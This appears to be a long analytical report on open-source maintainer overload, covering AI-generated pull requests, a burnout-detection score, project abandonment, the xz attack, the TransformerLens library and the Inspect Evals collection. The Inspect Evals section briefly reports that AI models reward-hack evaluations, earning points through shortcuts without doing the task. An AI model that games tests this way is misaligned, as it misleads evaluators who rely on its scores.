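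AI review is most useful for checks with a definite answer, such as whether the code builds, has tests or duplicates another pull request. It is less useful for deciding whether a change is pointless, which takes knowledge of what the project is for. Ordinary automation can also do many of the definite checks. Bots helped flag or close 119 of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, and only about two of those involved CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer.

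Another risk is that nobody reads the code. Lamb has noticed maintainers approving pull requests seemingly because a coding agent had approved them, and thinks the quality of the code has suffered. If one agent writes a change and another approves it, the queue gets shorter, but maintainers may have more bugs to fix later.

### Defences and their cost to newcomers

Some projects ask contributors to disclose their use of AI. More than half of the respondents to a survey by CNCF (2026), the foundation behind much cloud software, wanted disclosure in every case. But disclosure rules depend on honesty. According to LWN, curl added a question about AI use to its report form, but people stopped admitting they had used AI after three or four reports. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in only 14% of the pull requests in the slop study. If maintainers treat disclosed work with more suspicion,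 the rules mostly penalize contributors who disclose.

Caps on open pull requests are fairer to newcomers, who rarely need several at once. GitHub introduced a setting for them in June 2026, and curl's limit is now two. Caps stop one account from flooding a project but do little when many accounts each open a few pull requests. The flagged pull requests in the slop study came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had opened only one. This may partly explain why DataFusion's total kept rising.

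GitHub is also considering letting projects require a linked issue before anyone opens a pull request. Two thirds of the flagged pull requests already had one, so this rule would have stopped at most a third of them. Agents could also easily learn to add a link.

Approved-contributor lists are much stricter. GitHub lets a project limit pull requests to collaborators or turn them off, and a system called Vouch requires a trusted person to vouch for each newcomer. Inspect Evals also uses such a list, though perhaps not because of AI. These lists can block almost all slop from strangers, but they also block strangers' good fixes. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors most.

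Judging people by their profiles has a similar drawback. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, earlier contributors and accounts more than a year old, and concedes that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for newcomers. Maintainers can also misjudge what is AI-generated. Authors protested in only 4% of flagged cases, which Raskin and colleagues find partly reassuring, but a beginner whose own work gets called slop may leave without protesting.

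A gentler option is to close unsuitable pull requests automatically and explain how to fix them. Django, a framework for building websites, does this. Wiles (2026), who sits on Django's steering council, says in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* that it is working surprisingly well, and recommends being extra nice in these messages. He also suggests closing the issue tracker at weekends, which gives maintainers a rest without excluding anyone for long.

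A project with spare reviewers should probably first try caps and closing pull requests with an explanation. A project with one exhausted maintainer may reasonably choose a list of approved contributors, since newcomers gain nothing from a project whose maintainer has quit, but it will need another way to find future maintainers. GitHub suggests giving people credit for work such as sorting issues, which could let newcomers earn trust before they send any code. Agents can do some of that work too, so maintainers would still have to get to know the people behind the accounts.

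## Early signs of burnout and what happens when a maintainer leaves

A project that noticed a maintainer wearing down could try to lighten the load before that person quit. Burnout questionnaires aren't much use for this, because disengaged people are the least likely to fill one in and nobody can give one retroactively. Sanko and colleagues built BurnRiSc to look for the same signs of burnout in what people do and write on GitHub.

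### Fourteen signals and one score

BurnRiSc takes its two scales, exhaustion and disengagement, from the Oldenburg inventory. Each month it calculates seven signals of exhaustion and seven of disengagement from a contributor's commits, pull requests, reviews and comments. The two columns below are separate lists.

| Signs of exhaustion | Signs of disengagement |
|---|---|
| More activity outside the person's usual hours | Fewer commits |
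| Less energetic wording | Fewer reviews |
| Pull requests take longer to merge | More pull requests closed without merging |
| Phrases similar to "running on empty" | More pull requests opened and never closed |
| Flatter emotion, whether positive or negative | More "I" and less "we" |
| A smaller range of vocabulary | Phrases similar to "you decide" |
| Fewer new words | More negative wording |

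Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. A maintainer with a new baby may start coding at midnight, and one with a new job may commit less. Some signals also count towards one symptom of burnout and against another. For example, an angry comment counts towards disengagement because it is negative, but against exhaustion because it is emotional.

Some contributors do far more than others, so BurnRiSc compares each person only with their own past. For every signal it works out how the current month ranks against the person's earlier months, and how the trend over the past four months ranks against earlier trends. It averages the two rankings, smooths the result over several months to get x, and converts x into a score between 0 and 1:

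s = 1 / (1 + e^(−8(x − 0.65)))

If a maintainer's night-time work is higher than in 90% of earlier months, and its trend is steeper than 80% of earlier trends, then x is 0.85 and s is 0.83, ignoring the smoothing. In a typical month, x would be 0.5 and s would be 0.23.

The exhaustion score E is a weighted sum of the seven exhaustion signals, and D is the same for disengagement. The weights in each sum add up to 1:

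E = Σ wᵢsᵢ  D = Σ wⱼsⱼ  risk score = (E + D)/2

A maintainer with an E of 0.55 and a D of 0.31 has a risk score of 0.43. The researchers' threshold was 0.412, so they would flag the maintainer if the score stayed at 0.43 for three months.

Comparing people with themselves helps avoid flagging someone just for being prolific. Each person's highest score correlated only weakly (0.26) with a separate measure of their activity. But someone who was exhausted from the start would look normal. The method also needs a long record, and the researchers included only people with at least three years of history.

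### The test on 68 contributors

The researchers searched GitHub for people who had written publicly about being burned out, and confirmed ten cases in ten projects. From the same projects they took 12 people whose activity had collapsed without such a statement, and 46 others for comparison. Nobody filled in the Oldenburg questionnaire, so the researchers tested the score by checking whether it rises before people talk about burnout.

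In six of the ten cases, the score rose above the threshold 6 to 15 months before the disclosure and stayed there for at least three months. The researchers then also counted people whose highest score ever was above the threshold and came within the two years before disclosure, which raised the total to eight. BurnRiSc also flagged the other two, but 40 and 52 months ahead, which is too early to be much use.

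Eleven of the 46 comparison contributors (24%) also crossed the threshold at some point. Some of them may have burned out without disclosing it. But many flags were badly timed even among the ten people who did disclose burnout. They had 17 sustained rises in total, and only seven began in the two years before the person's disclosure. One person, who disclosed burnout in 2020, had four rises between 2015 and 2024.

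### How much ten cases can show

With 14 weights to set and only ten burnout cases, many combinations of weights would fit about equally well, and the best one may reflect chance features of those ten people. To guard against this, the researchers penalized weights that moved far from a reference value and repeated the fit with four sets of reference values. On average, off-hours activity and commit volume got the most weight.

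They also meant the twelve collapses to make up for the shortage of cases, but the formula they used prevents this. It adds two gaps between the groups' median scores:

(collapse − comparison) + (burnout − collapse) = burnout − comparison

The collapse group cancels out, so it helped to set the threshold but did not affect how well a set of weights scored. BurnRiSc flagged ten of the twelve collapses using both criteria. This result is less impressive because the researchers chose these people for a fall in activity, and a fall in commits is one of the most heavily weighted signals.

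The held-out test is better evidence. The researchers removed one burnout case, refitted the weights without it, and checked whether that person's highest score beat those of 80% of the comparison group. They repeated this for all ten cases, and seven passed. About two would pass by chance, so the score probably measures something real about these people. With only ten cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%.

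The held-out test also doesn't measure timing. Two of the ten people reached their highest score more than a year after they disclosed burnout, so passing the test doesn't show that a method gives early warning. All ten were also willing to write about burnout in public. A method that searches for phrases that express tiredness may partly detect that willingness, and could do worse with people who keep their burnout private.

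Across the whole sample, the researchers count 27 people above the threshold, 16 of them burnout or collapse cases, which gives a precision of 59%. (Their other results imply at least 18 such cases, so one of the counts must be wrong.) They call 59% a lower bound because some of the other 11 may have had undisclosed burnout. But the 59% figure applies only to their sample, where about a third of the people were cases because the researchers had sought them out.

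If 50 out of 1,000 maintainers were going to burn out, and BurnRiSc flagged 80% of them and 24% of the rest, it would flag 40 people correctly and 228 wrongly, a precision of 15%. If 200 were going to burn out, the precision would be 45%. The 24% false-alarm rate covers whole careers, so any single year would have fewer false alarms, but precision would still fall as burnout became rarer.

### Watching volunteers

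The harm from a false alarm depends on who sees the flag. Sanko and colleagues consider it small because a flag should lead only to a brief, friendly check-in, but a volunteer may not feel supported on learning that someone has been tracking their pronouns and late nights. An employer could use the same score to decide whose contract to renew. Anyone can calculate it without the maintainer's permission, because the code and the GitHub records are public.

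The researchers oppose using the score to evaluate people and acknowledge that consent is an open question. They also point out that people who expect to be judged may hide signs of burnout. AI could also hide some signs, since a coding agent can keep making commits for a disengaged person and a language model can write their comments.

For now, the most defensible use of BurnRiSc is probably for maintainers to run it on their own records and keep the results private. A public list of exhausted maintainers would help attackers, who have already exploited one such maintainer to get into a widely used project.

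### When nobody replaces the maintainer

A maintainer's departure often has no visible effect at first, because the current version still works. Then a change in other software breaks the project, or someone finds a security flaw, and nobody is left to review or release a fix. Anyone who wants to take over has to work out from the code why it was written that way, and may not have the passwords needed to publish a release.

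When a maintainer leaves, users can copy the code and maintain their own version, called a fork. They can also switch to another tool or keep using the old one, as most do. *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, by Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, studied 28,100 widely used JavaScript packages. Maintainers abandoned at least 15% of them between 2015 and 2020. Of the active projects that depended directly on an abandoned package, only 18% had removed it by September 2023, and those that removed it took 13.5 months on average.

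Replacing a package that still works may not be worth the effort, so failing to react isn't necessarily careless. Projects were about as likely to install a routine update (17%) as to react to an abandoned package, but far more likely to install a security fix (44%). Reacting may also be hard. *We Feel Like We're Winging It* (2023) found in interviews with 33 developers that they often tried several strategies to cope with an abandoned package.

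An explicit notice that a package is abandoned helps. At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package if its maintainers had announced that they were stopping rather than going quiet. Maintainers can give notice in a few minutes by archiving the repository or adding a line to the README, so even an exhausted maintainer can usually manage it.

### Truck factors and survival

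The harm also depends on the project's truck factor, which is the smallest number of people who together are main authors of at least half its files. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated truck factors from the history of the code. They identified each file's main author by looking at who created it and who had changed it most.

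In a project with ten files, Ana might be the main author of four, Bilal of three, Carmen of two and Dov of one. If Ana leaves, four files lose their main author, which is less than half. If Bilal leaves too, the total is seven, so the truck factor is 2. If Ana had also written Bilal's files, the truck factor would be 1.

This measure counts only code. If Ana is also the only one who can publish releases, losing her alone would stop releases, even with a truck factor of 2. Someone who answers every user but writes no code isn't counted.

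Among 1,932 popular GitHub projects, 57% had a truck factor of 1 and another 25% had a truck factor of 2. At some point, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their core developers, the people counted in the truck factor. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because at least one new core developer took over. Usually only one person did, and in 64% of cases they arrived within a year.

The 41% is probably too optimistic for projects in general. The researchers counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's latest one. If a lone developer left and nobody committed code again, that developer's last commit was also the project's, so the project didn't count as abandoned. The researchers also excluded projects openly labelled as unmaintained.

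Some core developers do come back. In the same data, 18% had at some point returned after more than a year without a commit. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, cites a study of 18 projects in which those who had left had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. Such returns help projects that can wait, but may come too late for users who need an urgent security fix.

Having many contributors did not protect a project. The projects that survived had a median of 32 developers, compared with 47 for those that didn't. Survivors were also younger, with a median age of three years compared with four. The researchers suggest that some of the older projects may have been finished, though finished software still needs someone to fix its bugs.

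### xz and a successor who was an attacker

Many Linux systems use xz, a tool for compressing files. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how an attacker took it over. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless, useful changes in October 2021. In spring 2022, other accounts began complaining about delays and calling for a new maintainer.

The maintainer, Lasse Collin, wrote that he hadn't lost interest, but that his ability to care was limited, mostly because of long-term mental health issues. He also reminded the people complaining that xz was an "unpaid hobby project". Someone replied that they were sorry to hear this, "but the community desires more", and suggested that he hand over part of the work. The email addresses behind the complaints never turned up anywhere else, so the accounts were probably fakes created to pressure him.

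Collin was already considering a bigger role for Tan, so it is hard to know how much difference the pressure made. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly. As co-maintainer, Tan no longer needed anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). In February 2024, Tan published a version with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in. The backdoor had reached development versions of Debian and Fedora, two Linux systems, when Andres Freund discovered it in late March.

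In his emails, Collin described having too little time and energy, though he didn't call it burnout. He had also done much of what people advise overstretched maintainers to do. He had found a capable contributor, worked with them for over a year and gradually given them more responsibility. Going from one maintainer to two seemed to make the project safer.

He had no alternative to Tan. With two or three other regular contributors, he could have compared candidates and had someone check Tan's releases. Even then, a reviewer could have missed the backdoor, because part of it was in the published package but not in the public code. The case is good reason to distrust strangers who press a tired maintainer to hand over control quickly, but one attack can't show how often this happens.

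### The planned end of Ingress NGINX

Ingress NGINX directs network traffic to programs that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. About half of cloud-native environments relied on it, according to Datadog research cited in Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026). For years, only one or two people developed it, working evenings and weekends. In 2024 they announced plans to wind it down and build a replacement, but hardly anyone offered to help and the replacement never matured. In November 2025, Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) announced that all updates would end in March 2026.

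The same day, Ayo (2025) asked in *ingress nginx EOL*, a message to a Kubernetes mailing list, how to help keep the security updates going. Benjamin Elder replied that the time to help had been more than a year earlier, because nobody can build the trust needed to take over such a project at the last moment. But Ayo had a fair complaint, because users had planned on the continued security patches promised in the notice at the top of the issue tracker.

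Another participant suggested paying the two maintainers to work on the project full-time. One of them, James Strong, answered, "Its not about money", and said that he and his colleague needed time and energy for life outside open source. They had already given the project five years after its original maintainer stepped down, so it had survived an earlier handover, as TransformerLens had. Elder called the volunteers overworked, but nothing Strong wrote shows that he was burned out.

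By January 2026, the committees in charge thought extra people could no longer save Ingress NGINX. Some of the flexible features that had made it popular had turned out to be security risks, and years of postponed repairs had piled up. Extra people might have made a difference earlier, when the maintainers were asking for them.

The final release of Ingress NGINX came on 13 March 2026, according to TechTarget's *CNCF Ingress Nginx retirement could leave some users at risk*. Existing installations kept working, which made it easy to put off replacing them. No alternative was a direct substitute. Some teams chose a newer kind of gateway over one that could reuse more of their old configuration, according to CNCF. Rancher, a Kubernetes vendor, limited any later patched versions to paying customers, according to its *Guide to Ingress NGINX Retirement*.

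Delay became more dangerous in November 2026, when CERT-EU's *Critical vulnerabilities in Nginx* (2026) described five flaws in NGINX, the separate web server the project relies on, that could let remote attackers run their own code. NGINX got fixes, but the retired Ingress NGINX project didn't. In *Kritiske Nginx-hull kan slippe hackere inn i Kubernetes* (Jørgenrud, 2026), Martin Ehrnst, a consultant who has moved several clients off Ingress NGINX, said he thought many more installations were affected than anyone knew. CERT-EU had no reports of attacks when it published its warning.

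Announcing the retirement was still better than abandoning the project without notice, because it gave users a date and a list of alternatives. The security committee also agreed to keep registering flaws in the old code, which helps anyone who maintains a fork. Strong (2026) confirmed in *Ingress-nginx final releases* that people could still download the old versions.

### What makes a handover succeed

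The best place to look for a successor is among people who already use the software and have contributed to it. In 59% of the projects that survived in the study by Avelino and colleagues, at least one of the new core developers had contributed before the old ones left. The researchers heard from 33 of these new developers, and 17 said they were motivated by their own use of the project, the most common motive given.

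Twelve said that friendly and active owners or members had helped, far more than mentioned anything else. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting access to the main repository, in some cases because the old maintainers had disappeared. These answers come only from people who succeeded. Those who gave up because nobody replied might have put access first.

A maintainer should therefore start looking for a successor well before leaving. The newcomer can begin with triage, move on to reviewing, and publish a release or two while the old maintainer is still there to answer questions. The old maintainer also needs to pass on the passwords, the release instructions and the reasons behind odd decisions in the code. After the xz backdoor, it seems wise to require a second person's approval for changes and releases, even when a trusted maintainer makes them. A project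 with only one active person can't do that, so it may need to borrow a reviewer from a project that depends on it.

All of this takes energy, which a burned-out maintainer doesn't have. They could ask a community maintenance organization, a group of volunteers who look after abandoned packages, to adopt the project. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) recommends relying on these organizations. If nobody suitable comes forward, archiving the project with a clear notice is safer for its users than giving control to the first stranger who asks.

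## The upkeep of TransformerLens and other interpretability libraries

At least four people have maintained TransformerLens since 2022, and they have kept releasing new versions. They have dealt with a growing list of requests, short-term funding and long stretches when one person did much of the work. These conditions can cause burnout, though the maintainers don't mention it when they describe their work in their announcements and funding appeals.

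### Two recorded handovers

Neel Nanda wrote the first version of TransformerLens and later stopped working on it. Manifund's funding page for a research project, *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, lists Joseph Bloom as a previous maintainer. At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, to take over.

Many pull requests had waited a long time for a reply. The 30 or so that the project merged in Meyer's first month came from about 20 people, according to Meyer, and some added support for new models such as Mixtral and LLaMA 3. The project already had people willing to write code but had lacked someone with the authority and time to review it. One part-time maintainer was enough to clear the queue. It was still short in early June, when TransformerLens' *Pull requests* listed seven, four of them unfinished drafts. The issue tracker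 was harder to clear, partly because many issues were requests for work that nobody had done yet.

The second handover took longer. Larson had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, followed his work on version 3 from the summer of 2025 and began contributing that autumn. After Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026, Meyer still helped with the release, and the project continued to list both as maintainers. This is close to the gradual handover that usually works best, and it avoided the main danger in the xz case because Meyer already knew his successor. But Larson came to the project through Meyer, so a sudden departure by Meyer might have gone much worse.

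### Why new models created so much work

Early versions of TransformerLens had a single implementation of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* explains that this let researchers switch models by changing the model name and keep using the same analysis code. But the library's own code became hard to read because it had to cover the quirks of every supported model family.

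To add a model family, a contributor first had to work out how it differed from the others and build those differences into the shared code. They then had to load the published weights into the new version, run the same text through it and the original, and check that the outputs matched. If the outputs differed, they had to find out why.

For example, OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, was fiddly to support in TransformerLens. Contributors had to add extra normalization steps, which rescale the numbers inside the model, and turn off a marker that the library normally put at the start of a text. They also had to correct the code for OLMo 2, which normalizes after its main computations. The work took three pull requests and at least six people, according to *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, the TransformerLens repository's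 front page and record of changes.

Meyer spoke to about a dozen users in his first weeks and found that many didn't know how to add a model. LLaMA models were also hard to include in the project's automated tests, because even the smallest had 7 billion parameters.

This demand grows with the release of new model designs as well as with the number of users, which was the only factor in the simple example of a growing library. Whenever an AI company releases an open model with a new design, researchers want to study it, and the library falls further behind even if nobody has found a bug. Larson writes that support for new models lagged behind the field and that the number of open issues requesting specific models kept growing.

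### What TransformerBridge changed

In 2024 Meyer listed three possible solutions: building a general wrapper around existing models, letting people publish support for new models as plugins, and making the shared code easier to configure. He thought it very likely that none would work out, but the wrapper became TransformerBridge, the main feature of version 3.0.

TransformerBridge runs the original model code from Hugging Face's Transformers library and attaches hooks, which are points where a researcher can read or change the model's activations. Each architecture needs an adapter that identifies the original model's attention layers, embedding and other parts. Writing an adapter still takes skill, but it doesn't require rebuilding the model.

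| Version | Architectures or model families | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | About 24 | About 200 |
| Version 3.0, April 2026 | 48 | 9,000 |
| Repository, summer 2026 | More than 140 | More than 15,000 |

The number of models rose 45-fold between the first two rows, while the number of architectures only doubled. One adapter covers every model that shares an architecture, including thousands of variants that other people have trained and uploaded, so the middle column better reflects how much the maintainers did. On Manifund during testing, Meyer was careful to describe support for almost 5,000 models as "hypothetical".

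The jump from 48 architectures to more than 140 came largely from AI. In April, Larson announced plans for a tool that would use Anthropic's Claude to draft adapters. By late summer, the project had merged a single pull request, written with Claude Fable 5, that added dozens of adapters. The project wanted this work, and it came with extensive tests, unlike the AI slop that other projects have struggled with.

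Even so, the list of missing architectures shrank only from 514 to 484 when the project updated its records in July 2026, because 49 came off the list but 19 new ones appeared. Many of those 484 are probably obscure, and nobody may ever ask for them. But the new arrivals show that the maintainers can't finish the work by writing a fixed number of adapters.

### The upkeep that came with the bridge

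Because TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's code, a change in that code can break it. Version 5 of Transformers changed how a function turned model output back into text, moved a setting for encoding word positions, changed the shape of some outputs, and removed an old setting for where to store downloads. The project had to adjust its code for all four changes while still supporting version 4. Version 5.13 later required another fix for layer names in Mamba models.

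The maintainers also have two systems to look after. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* says the old way of loading models will be removed in the next major version, but it has to keep working until then. The contributing guide warns that a fault in the test setup has forced the project to set aside the old system's acceptance tests, which check that the main features work together, so changes to that system's internals "land essentially untested" at that level. A maintainer can reasonably spend less effort on code that will soon be removed, but published experiments still depend on it.

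The TransformerLens migration guide says that moving to the new system takes most users only a few lines of code. Old hook names still work through aliases. These save users trouble, but Larson says they have "a real maintenance cost". Version 3.0 lacked the old option for spreading a large model over several graphics processors, and the guide asked people who needed it to file an issue. By the summer, the project had added a way to do this.

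Checking models may be the largest new job. Of the 15,585 models on the July list, the project had verified 1,109, or about 7%. The checks in that round started with the most downloaded models, so the verified ones probably account for much more than 7% of use. But models with more than about 10 billion parameters were too large for the computer running the tests, so for many of them the project instead checked a tiny model with the same design and random weights.

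Testing a miniature version of a model can miss errors that appear in the real one. Trinity, a family of models from the company Arcee, passed its checks in miniature. A real 6-billion-parameter version passed three groups of tests but failed badly in compatibility mode, which adjusts the weights to match the old system. Its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.87 when it should have been 2.34. The developers traced the problem to one of the adjustments and turned that adjustment off for Trinity models.

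That error was large enough for a researcher to notice. Others were less obvious:

- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, could stay on while researchers were studying one. The same input could then give different results each time.
- In compatibility mode, StarCoder2 models gave slightly wrong probabilities. The project's checking script had missed this because the relevant comparison was switched off.

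The TransformerLens developers recorded how they fixed both errors, but not whether either one had affected published research. Replacing the old design was probably still worthwhile, since it had silent errors too and researchers now study the real model by default. But a mistake in the shared bridge code, like a fix, can affect dozens of architectures at once.

### What the repository numbers show

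GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so the latest number roughly shows how many people have opened. A TransformerLens pull request opened on 4 June 2024 was number 625. The change that added support for Transformers version 5, in early 2026, was number 1,167, and one from about August 2026 was number 1,642. The project therefore received roughly 25 to 30 new items a month until early 2026 and 65 to 95 a month after that, depending on the exact dates of the two later ones.

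The increase is large, but much of it is the maintainers' own work. SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg* counted 36 pull requests and only four issues in one undated 30-day period when it still listed Meyer as the sole maintainer. If that month was typical, the project's difficulty was more the time each request took than the number of requests. Under the old design, an issue asking for a new model could take a minute to write and a contributor weeks to resolve.

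The tracker also leaves out some of the support work. The project sends users to a Slack group for longer discussions, and a supporter on Manifund said that Meyer volunteered to answer questions there. SourcePulse rates the project's responsiveness as "1 week", which doesn't show whether users were waiting for a first reply or a fix.

TransformerLens' *Releases* lists 11 changes in versions 2.12 and 2.13, seven of them by Meyer. Nearly all of his were housekeeping, such as upgrading dependencies, repairing the automated tests and correcting documentation. Other people added two model families, extended support for another and made partly specified hooks easier to inspect. Two releases are a small sample and don't establish a truck factor, but they fit the wider pattern in which contributors write features and the maintainer does the chores that keep the project usable.

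Reviewing can also take several rounds. In the summer of 2026, a contributor working with Claude wrote code to load saved results from a new analysis method. Larson's comments led to at least three sets of revisions. One fixed an error that would have made the code reject real files because it looked for a label they didn't use. The contributor made the revisions, but Larson had to know what a real file looked like to catch the error.

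TransformerLens had reached version 3.1.0 by 30 April 2026, less than two weeks after version 3.0 came out. DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026) recorded 19,350 downloads a week at the time. That figure includes automated downloads, so the number of researchers using the library is probably much lower. Development continued through the summer, with many changes made within days of each other.

### Short grants for a long job

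Meyer wrote in 2024 that he hoped to work on TransformerLens full-time for at least a year. In 2025 he asked on Manifund for $10,000 to spend two months on TransformerBridge, plus $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of that year.

The request for Meyer's own time works out to $60,000 a year, which is modest for an engineer with his experience. Even the full $30,000 would have come to less than $60 for each of the more than 500 public repositories that relied on the library.

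Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply. Manifund records a $13,000 donation from Nanda, exactly the amount for the first two months. He disclosed that he had created the library and that the work would benefit several of his own projects. Another supporter, Callum McDougall, who teaches interpretability with TransformerLens, called running such libraries "a neglected and difficult task".

In a later update, Meyer reported that version 3 was in beta and that full-time development had funding "through the end of the year", but he didn't name the source. He probably meant the end of 2025, since Larson was in charge by February 2026. If so, the project had enough money for the rest of the year, after an earlier request for only two months' worth. That was an improvement, but still a short period of funding for a project whose rewrite alone took more than a year.

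Individual maintainers can also no longer apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to people working on AI safety before it closed. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant, about $42,000, would pay someone like Meyer for about eight months at the rate he asked for.

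The fund's managers closed it because they wanted to do other work. Donors were very interested in AI safety at the time, so the closure is poor evidence that funding for the field is shrinking. The fund's successor began with about $1 million, enough for about two dozen grants of the old average size, and is trying to raise more. It plans to include small grants to individuals, so a maintainer can still apply, but may have to explain to new people why an existing library needs funding when nothing about it looks new.

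### SAELens and nnsight

SAELens is a library for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Bloom created it, and it works closely with TransformerLens. In 2024 the TransformerLens maintainers removed a feature they had just added for using these autoencoders and directed users to SAELens, which shifted some of the maintenance to that library.

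SAELens appears to have spread its work more widely. SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch* lists four maintainers, Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, though the list doesn't show how much each of them does. Tigges has since left the organization behind the library. Nanda wrote on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects* that he was sad Tigges had decided to move on, because Tigges had been the main person there with a research background. He gave no reason for the departure. Nanda asked Chanin to apply for funding and gave the full amount, $6,800.

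Nanda encouraged both Meyer and Chanin to apply, then provided much or all of the money they first asked for. This helped both libraries, and Nanda knows the field well enough to notice when a tool is in trouble. But the libraries relied on one donor's attention as well as on a few maintainers, and adding a second maintainer doesn't reduce their reliance on the donor.

*Fixing open issues in TransformerLens* (Duong, 2024), a course project, describes Duong's first contributions to open source. The Anthony Duong on the SAELens list is presumably the same person. If so, the time TransformerLens's maintainers spent reviewing a beginner's fixes helped train a maintainer for a neighbouring library. That is good for the field, though it didn't give Meyer a permanent colleague.

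nnsight, which helps researchers inspect and change models written in PyTorch, also leaves the original model in place. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes how it turns the researcher's changes into a set of instructions that can run on another machine. A companion service, NDIF, runs them on shared copies of large models, so that researchers don't need expensive hardware of their own. This avoids much of the reimplementation that burdened TransformerLens, but somebody has to keep the servers running. The paper is about the design, so it isn't evidence that nnsight's maintainers are overloaded or that they are coping well.

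### Whether Meyer burned out

Meyer faced several of the demands that can lead to burnout. He inherited a backlog, did much of the housekeeping himself, and got more requests as the whole field's output grew. His funding came in short stretches. After almost two years, in Larson's words, he needed "to take a step back".

That phrase is the closest thing to a sign of burnout in either release announcement, but it could mean something else. If Meyer's funding ran out at the end of 2025, the timing makes money a plausible explanation. He had also just spent months on a demanding redesign, and he might have wanted a rest without being burned out.

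Some evidence makes burnout less likely in Meyer's case. He had contributors who wrote code, users who thanked him publicly and enough freedom to redesign the library, all of which count as resources in the demands-resources account. He also didn't withdraw completely, as he helped his successor finish the release. This doesn't rule out burnout, since some burned-out maintainers keep going out of duty.

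Neither Meyer nor Larson complains of abusive users in the announcements. Meyer thanked "the many kind contributors", and Larson was very pleased with the contributions. People tend to be polite in release announcements, so the tone of the project's issue threads could be worse. Nanda said he had often heard complaints that adding models was difficult, which is a fair criticism.

On this evidence, TransformerLens is a good example of overload and insecure funding, but calling it a burnout case would be guessing about Meyer's health. The strain could return. When version 3.0 came out, Larson told users that "my calendar is always open" to anyone who had a feature idea or a critical bug, or just wanted to chat. These conversations are a good way to learn what researchers need, but if many users accept the offer, Larson will have much less time to review their code.

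## Inspect Evals and the upkeep of shared AI evaluations

Inspect Evals has had more staff than TransformerLens, and a government body has paid for much of its upkeep, but it still ran short of engineering time in the autumn of 2025. In 2026 the project stopped accepting code for new evaluations, and later stopped accepting fixes from strangers. The maintainers explained the first change but not the second, so attributing both to overload would be a mistake.

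### Why evaluations need constant care

Most evaluations start as research code. A team writes a test, runs it on a few models, publishes the results and moves on to the next paper. Other people may then want to run the test on hundreds of machines at once, or use it to check a new model before its release. In its September 2025 funding proposal, Arcadia Impact called research code "notoriously low quality" and argued that the people who write it have too little incentive to test it properly.

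An evaluation can also break when nobody has changed it. Version 4.0.0 of a Hugging Face library stopped some evaluations from working. MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, went offline after a copyright notice from The Art of Problem Solving, according to Arcadia Impact's list of evaluations. New versions of Python also create work. In September 2026 Inspect Evals didn't support Python 3.14, largely because other people's packages weren't ready. By November almost everything ran on 3.14, but Generality Labs warned that it had done less testing on that version, and one test of scientific knowledge still needed an older one.

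Tests of AI agents need a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run commands without damaging anything outside it. Each sandbox contains its own software, which someone has to keep working and secure. Some of these tests need up to 32 GB of memory, so a maintainer can't always check a fix on an ordinary laptop.

Some faults go unnoticed because the scores still look normal. If a faulty tool made 5 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a test of hacking skill, impossible to solve, a model that could have solved 20 challenges, including those five, would score 37.5% instead of 50%. Errors can also raise a score if a model finds a shortcut that earns the points without doing the task. This is called reward hacking, and users told Arcadia Impact about undetected cases of it.

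A mistake in shared code can spread when people copy the code. Writing in support of the proposal, a staff member at the UK AI Security Institute said that CAISI, the institute's US government counterpart, had based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. Eight people at the two institutes gave Arcadia Impact detailed feedback in September 2025. Some users didn't trust the implementations and ran their own checks, repeating work that a shared collection should have saved them.

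A test can have good code and still not measure what people think it does. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) covers writing tasks that reflect expert knowledge, scoring them reliably and checking that the results support the claims made from them. A software engineer can repair a sandbox but may need a biologist to judge whether the answer given for a biology question is correct.

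### How the team checked new evaluations

In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe how Arcadia Impact ran the collection when it held just over 70 evaluations. Some contributors submitted code on their own, while others joined volunteer cohorts in which one project manager supervised five to ten engineers for five weeks.

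A volunteer first wrote a plan for what the evaluation would measure, how it would score answers and how the team could verify the result. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before the first volunteer wrote the code. Volunteers then worked in pairs, checking each other's versions on part of the data. For every contribution, automated tests checked the basic functions, and someone read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a human could complete the tasks. This helped catch broken tools and reward hacking.

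The team also ran a leading model on the new version and compared its score with the original score. If the two differed by more than 5%, someone had to find out why. Gaps this large were fairly common because authors hadn't published details such as the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Sometimes the original code was buggy, so matching its score didn't prove the test was correct.

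Contributors ran the whole dataset when they could afford it. Otherwise they took a random part of it, spending at most $100 or using 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise, and the effect can be large. If a model's true score is 50% and the contributor runs 100 questions, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

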